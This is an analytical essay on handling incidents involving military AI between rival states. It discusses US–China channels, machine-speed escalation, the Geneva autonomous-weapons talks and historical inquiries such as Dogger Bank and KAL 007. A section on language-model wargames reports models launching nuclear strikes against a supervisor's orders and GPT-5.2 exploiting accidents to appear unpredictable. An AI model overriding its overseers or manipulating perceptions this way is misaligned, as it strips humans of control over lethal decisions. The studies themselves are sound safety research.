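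Outside experts mostly expect the channel to start with civilian cases. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. OpenAI's agents gained such access to the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise in July. Triolo added that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold with the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said that both leaders should be told quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command.

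Some people on the Chinese side seem to want firmer obligations than IAPS does. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, expected the November talks to cover how to grade risks, which incidents to report, how fast and with what information. It also called for more countries to have a voice and for consequences when a side fails to report. Such consequences would make reporting mandatory, whereas it is voluntary in the IAPS design. A firm deadline would help B, because B could point to a late notification as a breach. But it might also lead A to hide small faults that it would have reported under a voluntary system.

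It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place. United Daily News gave the date as 27 November, and on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the meeting as due that month. No known public report from early December confirms that officials met or cancelled. They may have met without announcing it, so the lack of news is weak evidence either way.

Trump and Xi discussed AI themselves in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes him giving a narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This version covers only the start of a large operation.

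The two versions would apply differently to the patrol boat. A person in A's navy sent the boat to sea, and a few shots at a cutter are hardly a major operation, so A could comply with the narrower version even if the classifier alone triggered the shots. The same shots would breach the broader version unless somebody had approved them.

The understanding appears in no written statement issued after the talks, VOA reported, so the two leaders left no common text that could settle the point. By contrast, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House included the commitment in its written account of the meeting. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that Xi told Trump their countries should ensure that "AI remains under human control",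 but that sentence does not mention military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, and it's doubtful that an outsider could check such a pledge at all.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make. He also said there were still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war. Officials could work through such scenarios in direct talks without revealing anything about their own systems.

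The two militaries also used a separate, older channel in the same month. Officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which dates from 1998. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026) reports that they reviewed a year's practice under the rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and chose topics for 2027. They had also met in Hawaii in May. A different group, which deals with crisis communication, held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November.

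These talks are the most natural place to negotiate an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, because the officers already discuss dangerous manoeuvres and have rules to amend. There is no public sign that they have put AI on the agenda. The two militaries are also working on a memorandum on accident prevention, but differing views within the American administration have slowed progress, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). It is not publicly known whether the memorandum will mention uncrewed or autonomous systems.

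### When nobody answers

Direct channels have failed in several crises of the kind governments built them to handle. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which Washington said was a mistake. Two years later, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island. Elmgren and Koh report that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered both times. In 1999 the United States was in A's position, because it had to explain an error to a rival that had good reason to doubt it was one.

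The defence ministries have their own telephone link, but each call requires 48 hours' notice. If A asked for a call as soon as the boat fired, the call would take place just as B's two-day deadline expired.

China did not use the defence link when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, or when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023. Elmgren and Koh point out that Beijing never formally suspended the link, but after Pelosi's visit it cancelled several related military talks, which left the link effectively unusable. The foreign ministry's cancellations included the maritime consultative talks, which had a narrow subject and regular meetings. This weakens the argument that those two features protect a channel.

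Better equipment would help leaders communicate if a cyberattack or a war had cut their ordinary lines, but it cannot make a government answer a call. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, is working on CATALINK, a global communications system meant to keep working under strain and so help prevent conflicts from starting or escalating. In *Before the first AI crisis*, from the same institute, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) emphasise practice and argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking.

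Some analysts think that Beijing stays silent on purpose because it believes crisis lines encourage risky American conduct. On this view, an American crew that expects a phone call to contain the damage will fly closer to the Chinese coast. If China's leaders think this way, they would expect a quicker and more reliable line to make the problem worse, and would want fewer American patrols before a better line.

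Chinese statements in 2026 are more favourable to such lines. At a summit with the American and Russian leaders on 19 November, Xi called for crisis communication mechanisms to reduce misjudgments, according to Global Times. Relations were good that week, which made this an easy statement to make. A better test will be how Beijing responds when an American ship or drone has just harmed Chinese personnel and Washington calls to explain.

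Elmgren and Koh expect that a rival is more likely to answer a direct line that is used routinely and has a narrow scope. If technical staff exchange messages every month, they know whom to call and have permission to reply. A government that wants to show anger can cancel a ministers' meeting, which everyone will notice, and leave the technical line open. Sudden silence on a line in regular use would also be harder to pass off as a missed call. A leader could still cut all contact, but would have to order it, whereas an idle line can go unanswered without anyone deciding to ignore it.

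Routine reports can also give B evidence that A produced before it had a shooting to excuse. Suppose that in March A had used the line to report that the same classifier had mistaken a fishing boat for a hostile craft. Suppose, again with invented figures, that such a report would precede half of all real malfunctions but only one in ten deliberate attacks. B's estimate of the chance of a malfunction would rise from 40% to about 77%, just above the 75% at which its cabinet would hold its fire. Without a report, the estimate would fall to about 27%, so an innocent A that had the line but reported no faults all year would be harder to believe than one that had never had a line.

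A could abuse this by filing reports of minor faults to have an excuse ready. If A filed a report before a quarter of its deliberate attacks, a report would raise B's estimate only to about 57%, too low to stop the strike. B can protect itself by checking the reports against its own observations. If A says that a boat approached a fishing vessel on 12 March, B may have the radar track. Reports therefore help A most when they describe something B could also see.

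## The case that no channel will work

State A's report of an earlier fault helps only if someone in state B has time to weigh it and A lets others check it. Sceptics doubt both conditions, arguing that autonomous weapons will finish an exchange of fire before any diplomat hears of it, and that the major military powers will never let outsiders examine their systems. If they are right, neutral inspectors and a direct line between the capitals would both fail.

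### Faster than an officer can react

The danger is greatest when both sides' weapons run on software. Suppose B has replaced its cutter with an armed uncrewed boat, which mistakes a turn by A's boat for an attack and fires ten rounds (all figures here are invented). A's boat follows a cautious rule and returns 80% of the fire it receives, so it fires eight. B's boat returns 150%, so it fires twelve. Each full exchange multiplies B's fire by 0.8 × 1.5, or 1.2. If each boat takes two seconds to respond, ten exchanges last 40 seconds, and by then B's bursts have grown from ten rounds to about 62. An officer on shore who needs a minute to read the alarm and send a stop command would be too late.

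Neither navy could find this problem by testing its own boat. In A's tests, its boat would always fire less than it receives. The exchange grows because of how the two rules combine, and each navy keeps its rule secret. If A's boat returned only 60% of the fire, the multiplier would be 0.9 and the exchange would die down, but A would have to know B's rule to choose that figure.

Something similar has happened in finance. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, by Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton, describes the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index fell by more than 9% in five minutes. Trading programs sold rapidly to one another, and human investors made the fall worse by selling too. Brown and his co-authors fear that human oversight would do little better in a war. A commander with minutes to respond to a software warning of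 an invasion cannot check it, and may trust the software.

The crash shows that programs can drive each other to a result nobody wanted, but not how likely this is at sea. Trading programs interact all day, while armed uncrewed boats from rival navies seldom meet. The paper also concedes that the definitive cause of the crash is still unknown.

Stock exchanges responded with "circuit breakers", which halt trading when prices move too fast. An exchange can do this because every trade passes through it, but nobody controls both navies. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law article therefore suggests that treaties require a breaker inside every military AI system. The breaker would trip when a measure of escalation, such as the number of combatants or the spread of the fighting, passed a threshold. Attacks would then pause on all sides while surveillance continued. The article acknowledges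 that an aggressor might stay just below the threshold. B would also have to trust that A had installed a working breaker, which is hard if A admits no inspectors.

### Language models in simulated crises

Sceptics can also point to experiments in which language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, play national leaders. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which eight copies of the same model each led an invented nation. Over 14 turns, each representing a day, the copies chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three starting situations (calm, after an invasion and after a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times.

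The study scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack. No model's score fell by a statistically significant amount during the game. When the game started calmly, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26, and roughly 0.2% of its actions were nuclear. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, but a version of GPT-4 without safety training used them in about 7% of its actions. Developers have long since replaced all five models, so these figures describe only older systems.

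Later researchers changed the 2024 game instead of repeating it exactly, so it is hard to say whether newer models escalate less. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* summarises a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that found similar behaviour in 12 more recent models, including nuclear strikes that violated a supervisor's orders. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) extends the 2024 design beyond escalation to other aspects of the models' behaviour, such as legal risk.

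One of the newer games contains a version of the patrol-boat problem. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Both players moved at the same time. Occasionally the program replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, to imitate a technical failure or an unauthorised act. The rival saw the attack, but only the player whose move had been changed learned that it was an accident.

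Accidents occurred in 86% of the games, and the rival could not distinguish them from deliberate moves. Some players tried to take advantage of their own accidents. After one, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its rival might now believe GPT-5.2 was willing to escalate unpredictably. Twice, GPT-5.2 chose a severe nuclear option and an accident escalated it to all-out war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no player chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

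Deadlines also seemed to make nuclear use more likely. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This is worrying for a cabinet with two days to decide, although Payne could not fully isolate the effect of deadlines because the games with them also had different storylines.

The rules of this game encouraged escalation, because the player who took the more violent action gained territory and a player with enough territory won. B would gain nothing comparable by striking A's port. The game also had no neutral inspector and no way for a player to prove that a move was an accident, so it shows how models behave without a third party but not whether one would help.

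Models recommended nuclear use much less often when tested in a different format. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios in thousands of variations and asked each question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of GLM's nuclear recommendations were threats, and no model recommended actual use in more than 1.9% of its answers. A single answer isn't comparable with a game of many turns, but the contrast with Payne's 95% suggests that the set-up strongly affects the result.

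The answers were also unstable. All five runs of the same escalation question gave the same answer only 43% of the time. Wording can push models in one direction too. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) found that all eight models became more escalatory when the scenario was framed around coercion.

Another experiment gives the sceptics less support. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had pairs of models choose repeatedly between attacking and doing nothing. Attacking a passive rival brought the best outcome, but mutual peace was better than mutual attack. Without communication, 52 of 80 games (65%) ended in war. When the models could send public messages, the number fell to 34 (42.5%), even though the messages were not binding.

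Almost all of these wars began in the first round, before either model could read a message from the other. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from knowing that a channel existed. If people behaved the same way, A and B would benefit from setting up a channel before the shooting, even if nobody had used it. However, Chupilkin warns against generalising from the models to states.

These experiments can show that a particular model gives unstable advice or leans towards force, which B's cabinet should want to know before it asks such a model whether to retaliate. In a simulated crisis between the United States and China that Jensen and colleagues cite, models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. But none of these studies can show how often real commands would escalate, because ministers answer to voters, officers can question an order, and people fear nuclear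 war in a way models may not. Rivera and colleagues describe their own results as an illustrative proof of concept.

The experiments are also weak evidence about escalation at machine speed, though sceptics may cite them for it. The patrol boat's classifier labels radar contacts and doesn't reason about a rival's credibility. The models in these games made decisions that leaders would take over hours or days, which may leave time for somebody to intervene.

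### Seconds, days and months

The sceptics are right that no ambassador or inspector can stop the exchange of fire, because it lasts seconds. Only the rules already in the boats' software, or a crew that switches the weapons off, can stop it.

A third party can help with the decision to retaliate, which takes hours or days, if A and B have prepared. Suppose they already have an agreement on inspections and contacts who will answer at night. In an invented example, the contacts might need four hours to start the procedure. The inspectors might then need 12 hours to travel, eight to copy the agreed records and 12 to make a first comparison. B's cabinet would have a preliminary finding after 36 hours, 12 hours before its two-day deadline. Without the agreement, A and B could spend those two days choosing inspectors.

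Even this schedule leaves little room for a delayed flight or a damaged log. A and B therefore also need a holding period, perhaps ten days, in which B does not retaliate and A keeps its boats in port. They should agree on its length and conditions in peacetime. If A first asks for ten days after four coastguards have died, B will suspect it is stalling. With a clause both signed a year earlier, B's ministers can say they are following a procedure that would have protected their own navy too. The clause would have to let either side defend itself against a new attack, and it would not restrain a cabinet that had already decided to strike.

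Sceptics can reasonably reply that there is time to decide on retaliation only as long as people make the decision. If B authorises its coastal missiles to fire automatically at the home port of any boat that attacks a cutter, retaliation also takes seconds. The preparations would then be useless, however good the inspectors were. The narrower version of what Trump and Xi reportedly agreed, that no major operation should start without human involvement, would preserve that time if both states kept to it.

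A settlement takes weeks or months. A and B have to agree on compensation, on repairs to the classifier and on whether the boats may return to sea. That gives a third party time to examine the evidence properly. Even if its findings come too late to prevent one retaliatory strike, they could still discourage a second.

### What governments refused in Geneva

These preparations require governments to accept outside scrutiny in peacetime, and sceptics doubt that the major powers will. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* notes that New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. Its expiry supports the sceptics' doubts, as do the latest talks on autonomous weapons.

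The Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. The 1980 treaty restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that a group of government experts had already reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. The experts had not settled whether the instrument should be legally binding.

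The conference didn't settle it either. It gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, Anews reported. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding instrument was still possible. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had wanted to begin negotiating a rulebook, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters, reports that about 100 states favoured binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed.

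IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports that the United States wanted states to draft non-binding guidelines over five years. At the previous review conference, in 2021, it had emphasised the benefits of autonomous weapons, including precision, according to Haber24's *BM Müzakereleri 'Katil Robotlar' Üzerine Müzakereleri Başlatmakta Başarısız Oldu*. On this view, a ban could rule out weapons that are more accurate than older ones. Guidelines would also be easier to revise as the technology changed, but B could not hold A to them after a shooting.

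Russia's foreign ministry argued in 2018 that existing international rules were sufficient, according to Meduza's *Сторонники запрета боевых роботов не получили поддержки в ООН* (2018). At the 2026 conference its delegates fought mainly over procedure. IBTimes UK reported that they blocked the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session, which no other state supported, and that a Russian representative accused the European Union of making "politically motivated statements". The news reports name Israel as an opponent without giving its reasons. *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report published by WFTV, attributes Russian and American resistance to a wish for more freedom to develop such weapons, though neither government describes its position that way.

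News reports of the conference describe a dispute over prohibitions, restrictions and whether these should be binding. They don't mention verification or inquiries into incidents. Delegates may have raised those subjects in working papers or closed meetings, but neither is in the reported mandate. Procedural disagreements also kept the conference from reviewing how states were carrying out the existing convention, which Nakamitsu said was disappointing.

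The outcome suggests that this forum is unlikely to create a neutral inspectorate, since a single government could block one. It is weaker evidence against an agreement between two states. Limits on autonomous weapons would restrict what a military can build or use every day, while an incident agreement would apply only after something had gone wrong, and A and B would not need 126 other governments to approve it.

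The United States opposed binding limits in Geneva two months after it announced an incident channel with China. A government can evidently reject limits on its own weapons and still want to know why a rival's weapon fired. But the channel involves no outsiders, so it doesn't show that either country would let a neutral team examine a weapon. The roughly 100 states that wanted binding rules might be more willing to try such an inspection. If A and B were both among them, the sceptics' argument about political will would be much weaker than in a dispute between the United States and China.

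## What neutral parties achieved in past incidents

In 1904, when the British prime minister thought war as likely as not, Britain and Russia referred a naval shooting much like the patrol boat incident to an international inquiry. In later incidents, governments have hidden evidence, investigated without the accused state, not acted on a call for a joint inquiry, or used a neutral embassy only to carry messages. None of these cases involved AI, but in each one a state had to judge what a rival had intended by using force, or whether the rival would use it again, as B must after the shooting.

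### Dogger Bank, 1904–05

In October 1904, Russia was at war with Japan and its Baltic fleet was sailing to the Pacific. In the early hours of 22 October, part of the fleet fired on British trawlers near the Dogger Bank, a fishing ground in the North Sea. The firing lasted ten to twelve minutes, sank one boat, killed two men and wounded six. Five admirals later traced the chain of errors in a report, which the American ambassador in London sent home with a covering letter, *Ambassador Choate to the Secretary of State* (Choate, 1905).

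Russian agents had warned the fleet's commander, Admiral Rozhestvensky, to expect Japanese torpedo boats, and he had no way to check the warnings. On the evening before the shooting, the Kamchatka, a transport that had fallen behind, fired on a Swedish vessel and several others, then radioed that torpedo boats were attacking it from all sides. The admiral worked out that these boats could reach him at about one in the morning. His standing orders allowed the officer of the watch to open fire on an obvious attack from ahead without asking anyone. At about one o'clock, the lookouts saw a green rocket, the fishing fleet's signal to trawl on the starboard side. Then they saw an unlit vessel they took for a torpedo boat, and the admiral gave the order to fire.

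An AI weapon could repeat the sequence that led Russian warships to fire on British trawlers at Dogger Bank in 1904. A false report could raise its alert level, its rules could let it fire without approval, and it could mistake a harmless vessel for a threat. The Russians could have identified the trawlers better that night. Another division of their fleet had met the trawlers earlier, lit up the nearest ones with a searchlight, seen that they were harmless and sailed on.

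Lebow (1978), in *Accidentes y crisis*, reconstructs the week that followed. On 26 October Britain demanded that the fleet stop at Vigo in Spain and put the responsible officers ashore, and that Russia investigate fully and impartially. Arthur Balfour, the prime minister, planned to use a public speech on 28 October to announce either Russia's acceptance or something close to a declaration of war. He put the chance of war at 50%. By the evening of the 26th the Royal Navy had 28 battleships and 44 cruisers near Gibraltar, ready to intercept the Russians.

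Britain wanted its own officers to take part in the investigation, which the Russian government found humiliating. Paul Cambon, the French ambassador in London, sat in on the talks, translated and suggested an international inquiry instead. France was Russia's ally and had recently settled its differences with Britain, so both sides trusted him. The tsar had promoted international arbitration at The Hague and could accept an international body without seeming to give in to London. According to Lebow, the Russian foreign minister helped by presenting the idea to the tsar as his own. Balfour left for Southampton on the morning of 28 October, six days after the shooting, before any answer had come, and learned of the tsar's agreement only when he arrived.

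Balfour, Britain's prime minister, cut the passages of his speech that amounted to a declaration of war and announced a settlement instead. The Spectator (1904) reported that Russia would hold the ships concerned at Vigo, pay liberal compensation and take precautions against a repetition. Balfour also ridiculed the admiral's claim that torpedo boats had attacked him. He had therefore decided what had happened before the commission existed, and he needed the commission to give Russia an acceptable way to answer for its fleet's actions. Russia still conceded less than Britain had first demanded. Newspapers kept by the National Library of New Zealand report that only four officers stayed behind as witnesses when the fleet left Vigo.

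The two governments signed the terms on 25 November. Under the UK Foreign Office's *Declaration between the United Kingdom and Russia* (1904), Britain, Russia, France and the United States each supplied a senior naval officer, and these four chose a fifth, an Austro-Hungarian admiral. The commission decided by majority vote, so neither Britain nor Russia could block a finding. Its mandate also covered responsibility and "the degree of blame", which goes beyond the pure fact-finding that Braverman recommends. Members of the British cabinet thought that their country's reputation as a great power was at stake, but the inquiry went ahead despite the Hague advice to keep inquiries away from disputes over honour.

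The commissioners met in Paris in January, where the two sides cross-examined each other's witnesses. The commissioners had the admiral's report, the fishermen's testimony, the observations of a British steamer's captain who had watched the fleet pass, and marks on the ships. Shells of two small calibres had struck the Russian cruiser Aurora, so the commissioners suspected that the flagship's lookouts had first fired on one of their own ships. They admitted they could not establish why the firing on the port side continued.

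On 26 February 1905 a majority of the commissioners reported that there had been no torpedo boats and that opening fire was "not justifiable", but the Russian commissioner disagreed. All five then declared that their findings cast no discredit on the admiral's military qualities or humanity, which made the report easier for Russia to accept. The Conversation's *Churkin’s promise* gives Russia's payment as £65,000, and the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Dogger Bank Case* gives it as about $300,000.

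The commission's findings came four months after the danger of war had passed, so they can't have removed it. Cambon's proposal did much to remove it, by turning a demand that Russia thought humiliating into one it could accept. The British fleet also deserves some credit, since The Conversation attributes Russia's consent to a threat to keep Russian ships from leaving Vigo. The British government did not wait for the commission's findings before trying to make its fishermen safer. Balfour told Parliament on 22 February that he relied on Russia's assurance that it had issued special instructions to its whole fleet (Hansard, 1905).

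### A recorder hidden for nine years

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, killing all 269 people on board. The airliner had drifted off its route from Anchorage to Seoul and crossed Soviet territory. The Soviet Union accused the United States of using the flight for espionage, which the US government denied.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets the rules for civil aviation, began an investigation that year without the flight recorders. Soviet searchers had located the cockpit voice recorder in October 1983, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet Story on KAL Shootdown Unravels With Transcripts' Release*, and their government kept the discovery secret. It could do so because its own divers could reach the wreckage.

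Russian President Boris Yeltsin released documents on the case in October 1992. The Moscow Times' *Koreans, Japanese Want More From KAL Data* reported that South Korean officials complained they had received only a transcript of the last minutes of radio traffic and not the recorder itself. They had good reason to object, because whoever makes a transcript decides what goes into it, while an investigator with the tape can listen for sounds that nobody wrote down. B should expect the same difference between a printed summary of the patrol boat's log and the original file.

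In December 1992 ICAO's governing council voted to complete the old investigation. ICAO's *Report of the Completion of the Fact-Finding Investigation* (1993) followed just over five months later. Russia had by then handed over the original tapes from both recorders, and ICAO's investigators read them out at French laboratories. They also visited the United States, South Korea, Japan and Russia, where they met three of the divers who had searched for the recorders. The Americans gave them the National Security Agency's transcript of the Soviet fighters' radio transmissions. In May 1993 the investigators explained their findings to representatives of the four states before submitting the report.

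ICAO found no sign in the voice recording that the crew knew they were off course or that fighters were pursuing them. It also found that both recorders had stopped 1 minute 44 seconds after the missile hit, and it could not establish whether the pilots had kept any control of the aircraft. Investigators learned far more than they could have in 1983, but the findings did not settle who was to blame. The Christian Science Monitor's *More Facts on Flight 007* (1993) complained that the latest official report from Moscow still blamed the airliner's crew.

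The recorders were also on the victim's aircraft. They could show what the Korean pilots did and said, but investigators needed other evidence of what the Soviet pilots did, including recordings that a rival of the Soviet Union had made in secret. In the patrol-boat case, the most useful records are on the weapon that fired. The nearest equivalent to a flight recorder would be a protected log of what the sensors detected, how the software interpreted it and which orders arrived, and A might be as reluctant to hand it over as the Soviet Union was.

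ICAO did not calm the crisis of 1983. The two superpowers got through it while the central evidence was still hidden, and the tapes were released only after the Soviet Union had dissolved. ICAO had more influence on safety. Its first investigation lacked the best evidence about what had happened, but it helped lead the agency to amend its rules on the interception of civil aircraft.

### Inquiries run by one side

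On 26 March 2010 the South Korean warship Cheonan sank off the Korean coast and 46 of its crew died. South Korea led a joint civilian and military investigation with experts from Australia, Canada, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States, as RFE/RL reported. The investigators concluded that a North Korean torpedo had sunk the ship. North Korea denied involvement and offered to send its own team, but South Korea refused.

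On 9 July, fifteen weeks after the sinking, the UN Security Council agreed on a statement. The Council condemned the attack, expressed deep concern "in view of the findings" of the investigation, and took note of North Korea's denial, but did not itself say who was responsible (UN Security Council, 2010). Trenin (2010), in *UN Security Council Resolution on the North Korean Torpedo Attack*, explains the omission as a concession to secure China's agreement. Each government could interpret the text as it preferred, and the White House's *Statement on the UN Security Council Presidential Statement on the Cheonan* called it an endorsement of the findings.

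This inquiry was not neutral, even though it included foreign experts. The victim's government led it, the accused state had no part in it, and the foreign experts came from the United States, three of its military allies, and Sweden, which was not an ally. A more neutral team might not have persuaded China, which might have rejected any finding against North Korea. But China would have found it harder to dismiss a report that its own experts had helped to write. The inquiry also failed to bring lasting calm. In November 2010 North Korea shelled the South Korean island of Yeonpyeong.

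The investigation of India's accidental missile launch in 2022 was flawed because the state that fired the weapon investigated itself. On 9 March, a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that can carry a nuclear warhead, flew from India into Pakistan and crashed without hurting anyone. Pakistan asked for a joint investigation, but India set up an internal court of inquiry. The Indian Air Force announced the result on 23 August. The court had found that three officers departed from standard procedures, and the government dismissed them (Kadidal, 2022, for the defence publisher Janes).

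Pakistan rejected this the next day. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs repeated the demand for a joint probe in *Pakistan rejects India’s purported closure of the incident*. Pakistan also questioned why India had been slow to admit the launch, according to Arab News' *Pakistan rejects India’s inquiry into accidental firing of missile, demands joint investigation* (2022).

Dismissing the officers was a real sacrifice for India, so it was somewhat better evidence of an accident than a bare statement. But it did not answer Pakistan's question from March about how India's safeguards were meant to prevent an accidental launch. If three officers could fire the missile by departing from procedure, other officers might do the same. Lebow identifies the fear of repetition as one of the main reasons an accident becomes a crisis, and an internal inquiry that blames individuals leaves this fear in place.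 B would have the same fear if A dismissed the engineer who had trained the classifier but told B nothing about the other boats.

Even so, the two nuclear-armed rivals avoided a crisis because there were no casualties, according to Business Recorder's *FO rejects India’s 'purported closure' of incident involving firing of missile*. That explanation is plausible but hard to test. The same accidental launch could have been far more dangerous if the missile had hit a busy street. The case does show that two hostile states can get through an accidental launch without a third party, so calm after an incident is weak evidence that an intermediary brought it about.

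### A fax machine in Tehran

When the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani on 3 January 2020, it was clear who had attacked and that the attack was deliberate. Each government needed to know how far the other would go next. They had no diplomatic relations, but Switzerland represented American interests in Iran as the protecting power.

Within hours of the Soleimani strike, the United States sent Iran an encrypted warning not to escalate, using a fax machine in a sealed room of the Swiss embassy in Tehran. The Swiss ambassador, Markus Leitner, delivered it by hand to Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, early the next morning, according to The Times of Israel's *Swiss back channel helped defuse US-Iran tensions after Soleimani strike*. Zarif responded angrily and called the American secretary of state a bully. Two days later he asked the ambassador to pass on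 a more restrained answer, and the two governments exchanged further messages.

On 8 January Iran fired missiles at American bases in Iraq. It then told Washington through the Swiss channel that the attack was its retaliation and that it would stop there, according to a New York Times report relayed in Asia Business Daily's *US and Iran Reverse Crisis Through Secret Messages via Swiss Embassy*. Iran could have lied, but the United States could check the message by watching whether more missiles came. Iran also had a reason to send it quickly, because an American commander who expected a second wave might have struck the launch sites first.

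The evidence that the channel worked is weaker than the number of news stories suggests, because most of them repeat the Wall Street Journal or the New York Times, and the Journal relied on anonymous officials. A senior American official credited the Swiss with helping to "avoid miscalculation" (The Washington Times, 2020). A former Swiss ambassador who had been in charge of such secret communications made a similar claim in Fortune (2026), but wrote that he could "only assume" what messages the two capitals had exchanged in this case.

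The situation may also have calmed because the United States initially reported no casualties from Iran's missiles, and President Trump chose sanctions over another strike. The Pentagon later diagnosed brain injuries in more than a hundred soldiers, but by then the immediate danger had passed. If the missiles had killed thirty people, a fax sent through the Swiss might have made little difference. Crisis Group, a conflict research and prevention organization, counts January 2020 among three occasions when the two countries came to the brink of war, and describes them as having no effective communication channel. The Swiss link could carry a few urgent messages, but that is much less than a regular working relationship between two militaries.

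The channel probably made a misreading less likely, especially after the missile strike. It is unknown how close the two sides were to one.

### What the statistics can tell

Five cases are too few to give a success rate. The International Crisis Behavior project, which codes international crises from 1918 onwards, provides a larger sample. *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues, 2006) used the project's records for 1918 to 2001 to compare three styles of mediation. A facilitator provides roughly what diplomats call good offices, a formulator also proposes terms, and a manipulator adds pressure or rewards.

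The study measured whether each crisis ended in a formal agreement, whether mediation helped end it, and whether tension fell afterwards. Manipulation had the strongest effect on the first two outcomes, and facilitation did the most to produce a lasting reduction in tension. In the first two days, when A and B most need to stop, a powerful state that can use threats and money might therefore do more than a small neutral one, but a discreet messenger might serve them better over the following years. The ranking only compares styles with one another, so B's cabinet can't use it to estimate how many percentage points a mediator would take off the risk of war.

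*Mediating International Crises*, an earlier study with the same historical data, reports that crises with a mediator ended in compromise and agreement more often than those without one, and tended towards lower tension in the long term. However, Beardsley's book *The Mediation Dilemma*, as summarised by Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2024), argues that mediation does well at easing conflict in the short run but less well later. One possible reason is that two states may accept terms under a mediator's pressure that they would not have chosen themselves, and reopen the dispute once the mediator has moved on.

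All comparisons of mediated and unmediated crises face a selection problem, because mediators don't enter crises at random. Suppose, with invented figures, that in 100 crises both governments want a way out, and 10% end in war. In another 100, at least one government is ready to fight, and 60% end in war. Suppose also that mediation has no effect, but that governments looking for a way out accept it more readily, so mediators work on 80 crises of the first kind and 20 of the second. The mediated group then has 20 wars (8 + 12) in 100 crises, and the unmediated group has 50 (2 + 48). Mediation would appear to prevent 30 wars, but the whole difference comes from which crises had mediators.

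The comparison can also make mediation look harmful when it helps. Suppose a mediator halves the risk of war in every crisis, from 10% to 5% in easy ones and from 60% to 30% in hard ones, but outsiders step in mainly when things look desperate. The mediated group, with 20 easy crises and 80 hard ones, has 1 + 24 = 25 wars. The unmediated group, with 80 easy crises and 20 hard ones, has 8 + 12 = 20. Real data probably contain both patterns, and a raw difference between the two groups doesn't show which is stronger.

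Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing crises that were equally violent and involved similar states and stakes. This fails where nobody recorded the important difference, such as what a prime minister privately wanted. A more elaborate method estimates two equations together, one for whether a crisis attracts a mediator and one for how it ends, and allows the same unrecorded factors to affect both. It works best when some factor affects whether a mediator arrives but does not otherwise affect the outcome, and such a factor is hard to find.

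Experiments avoid this selection problem because the researchers decide which groups get a mediator. *Mediating International Crises* also used simulated negotiations with human subjects. Mediation again made agreement more likely. It also shortened the crises and left participants more satisfied with the result. Selection therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole historical pattern. But participants in a simulation don't have to face voters or the families of dead coastguards, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real crises.

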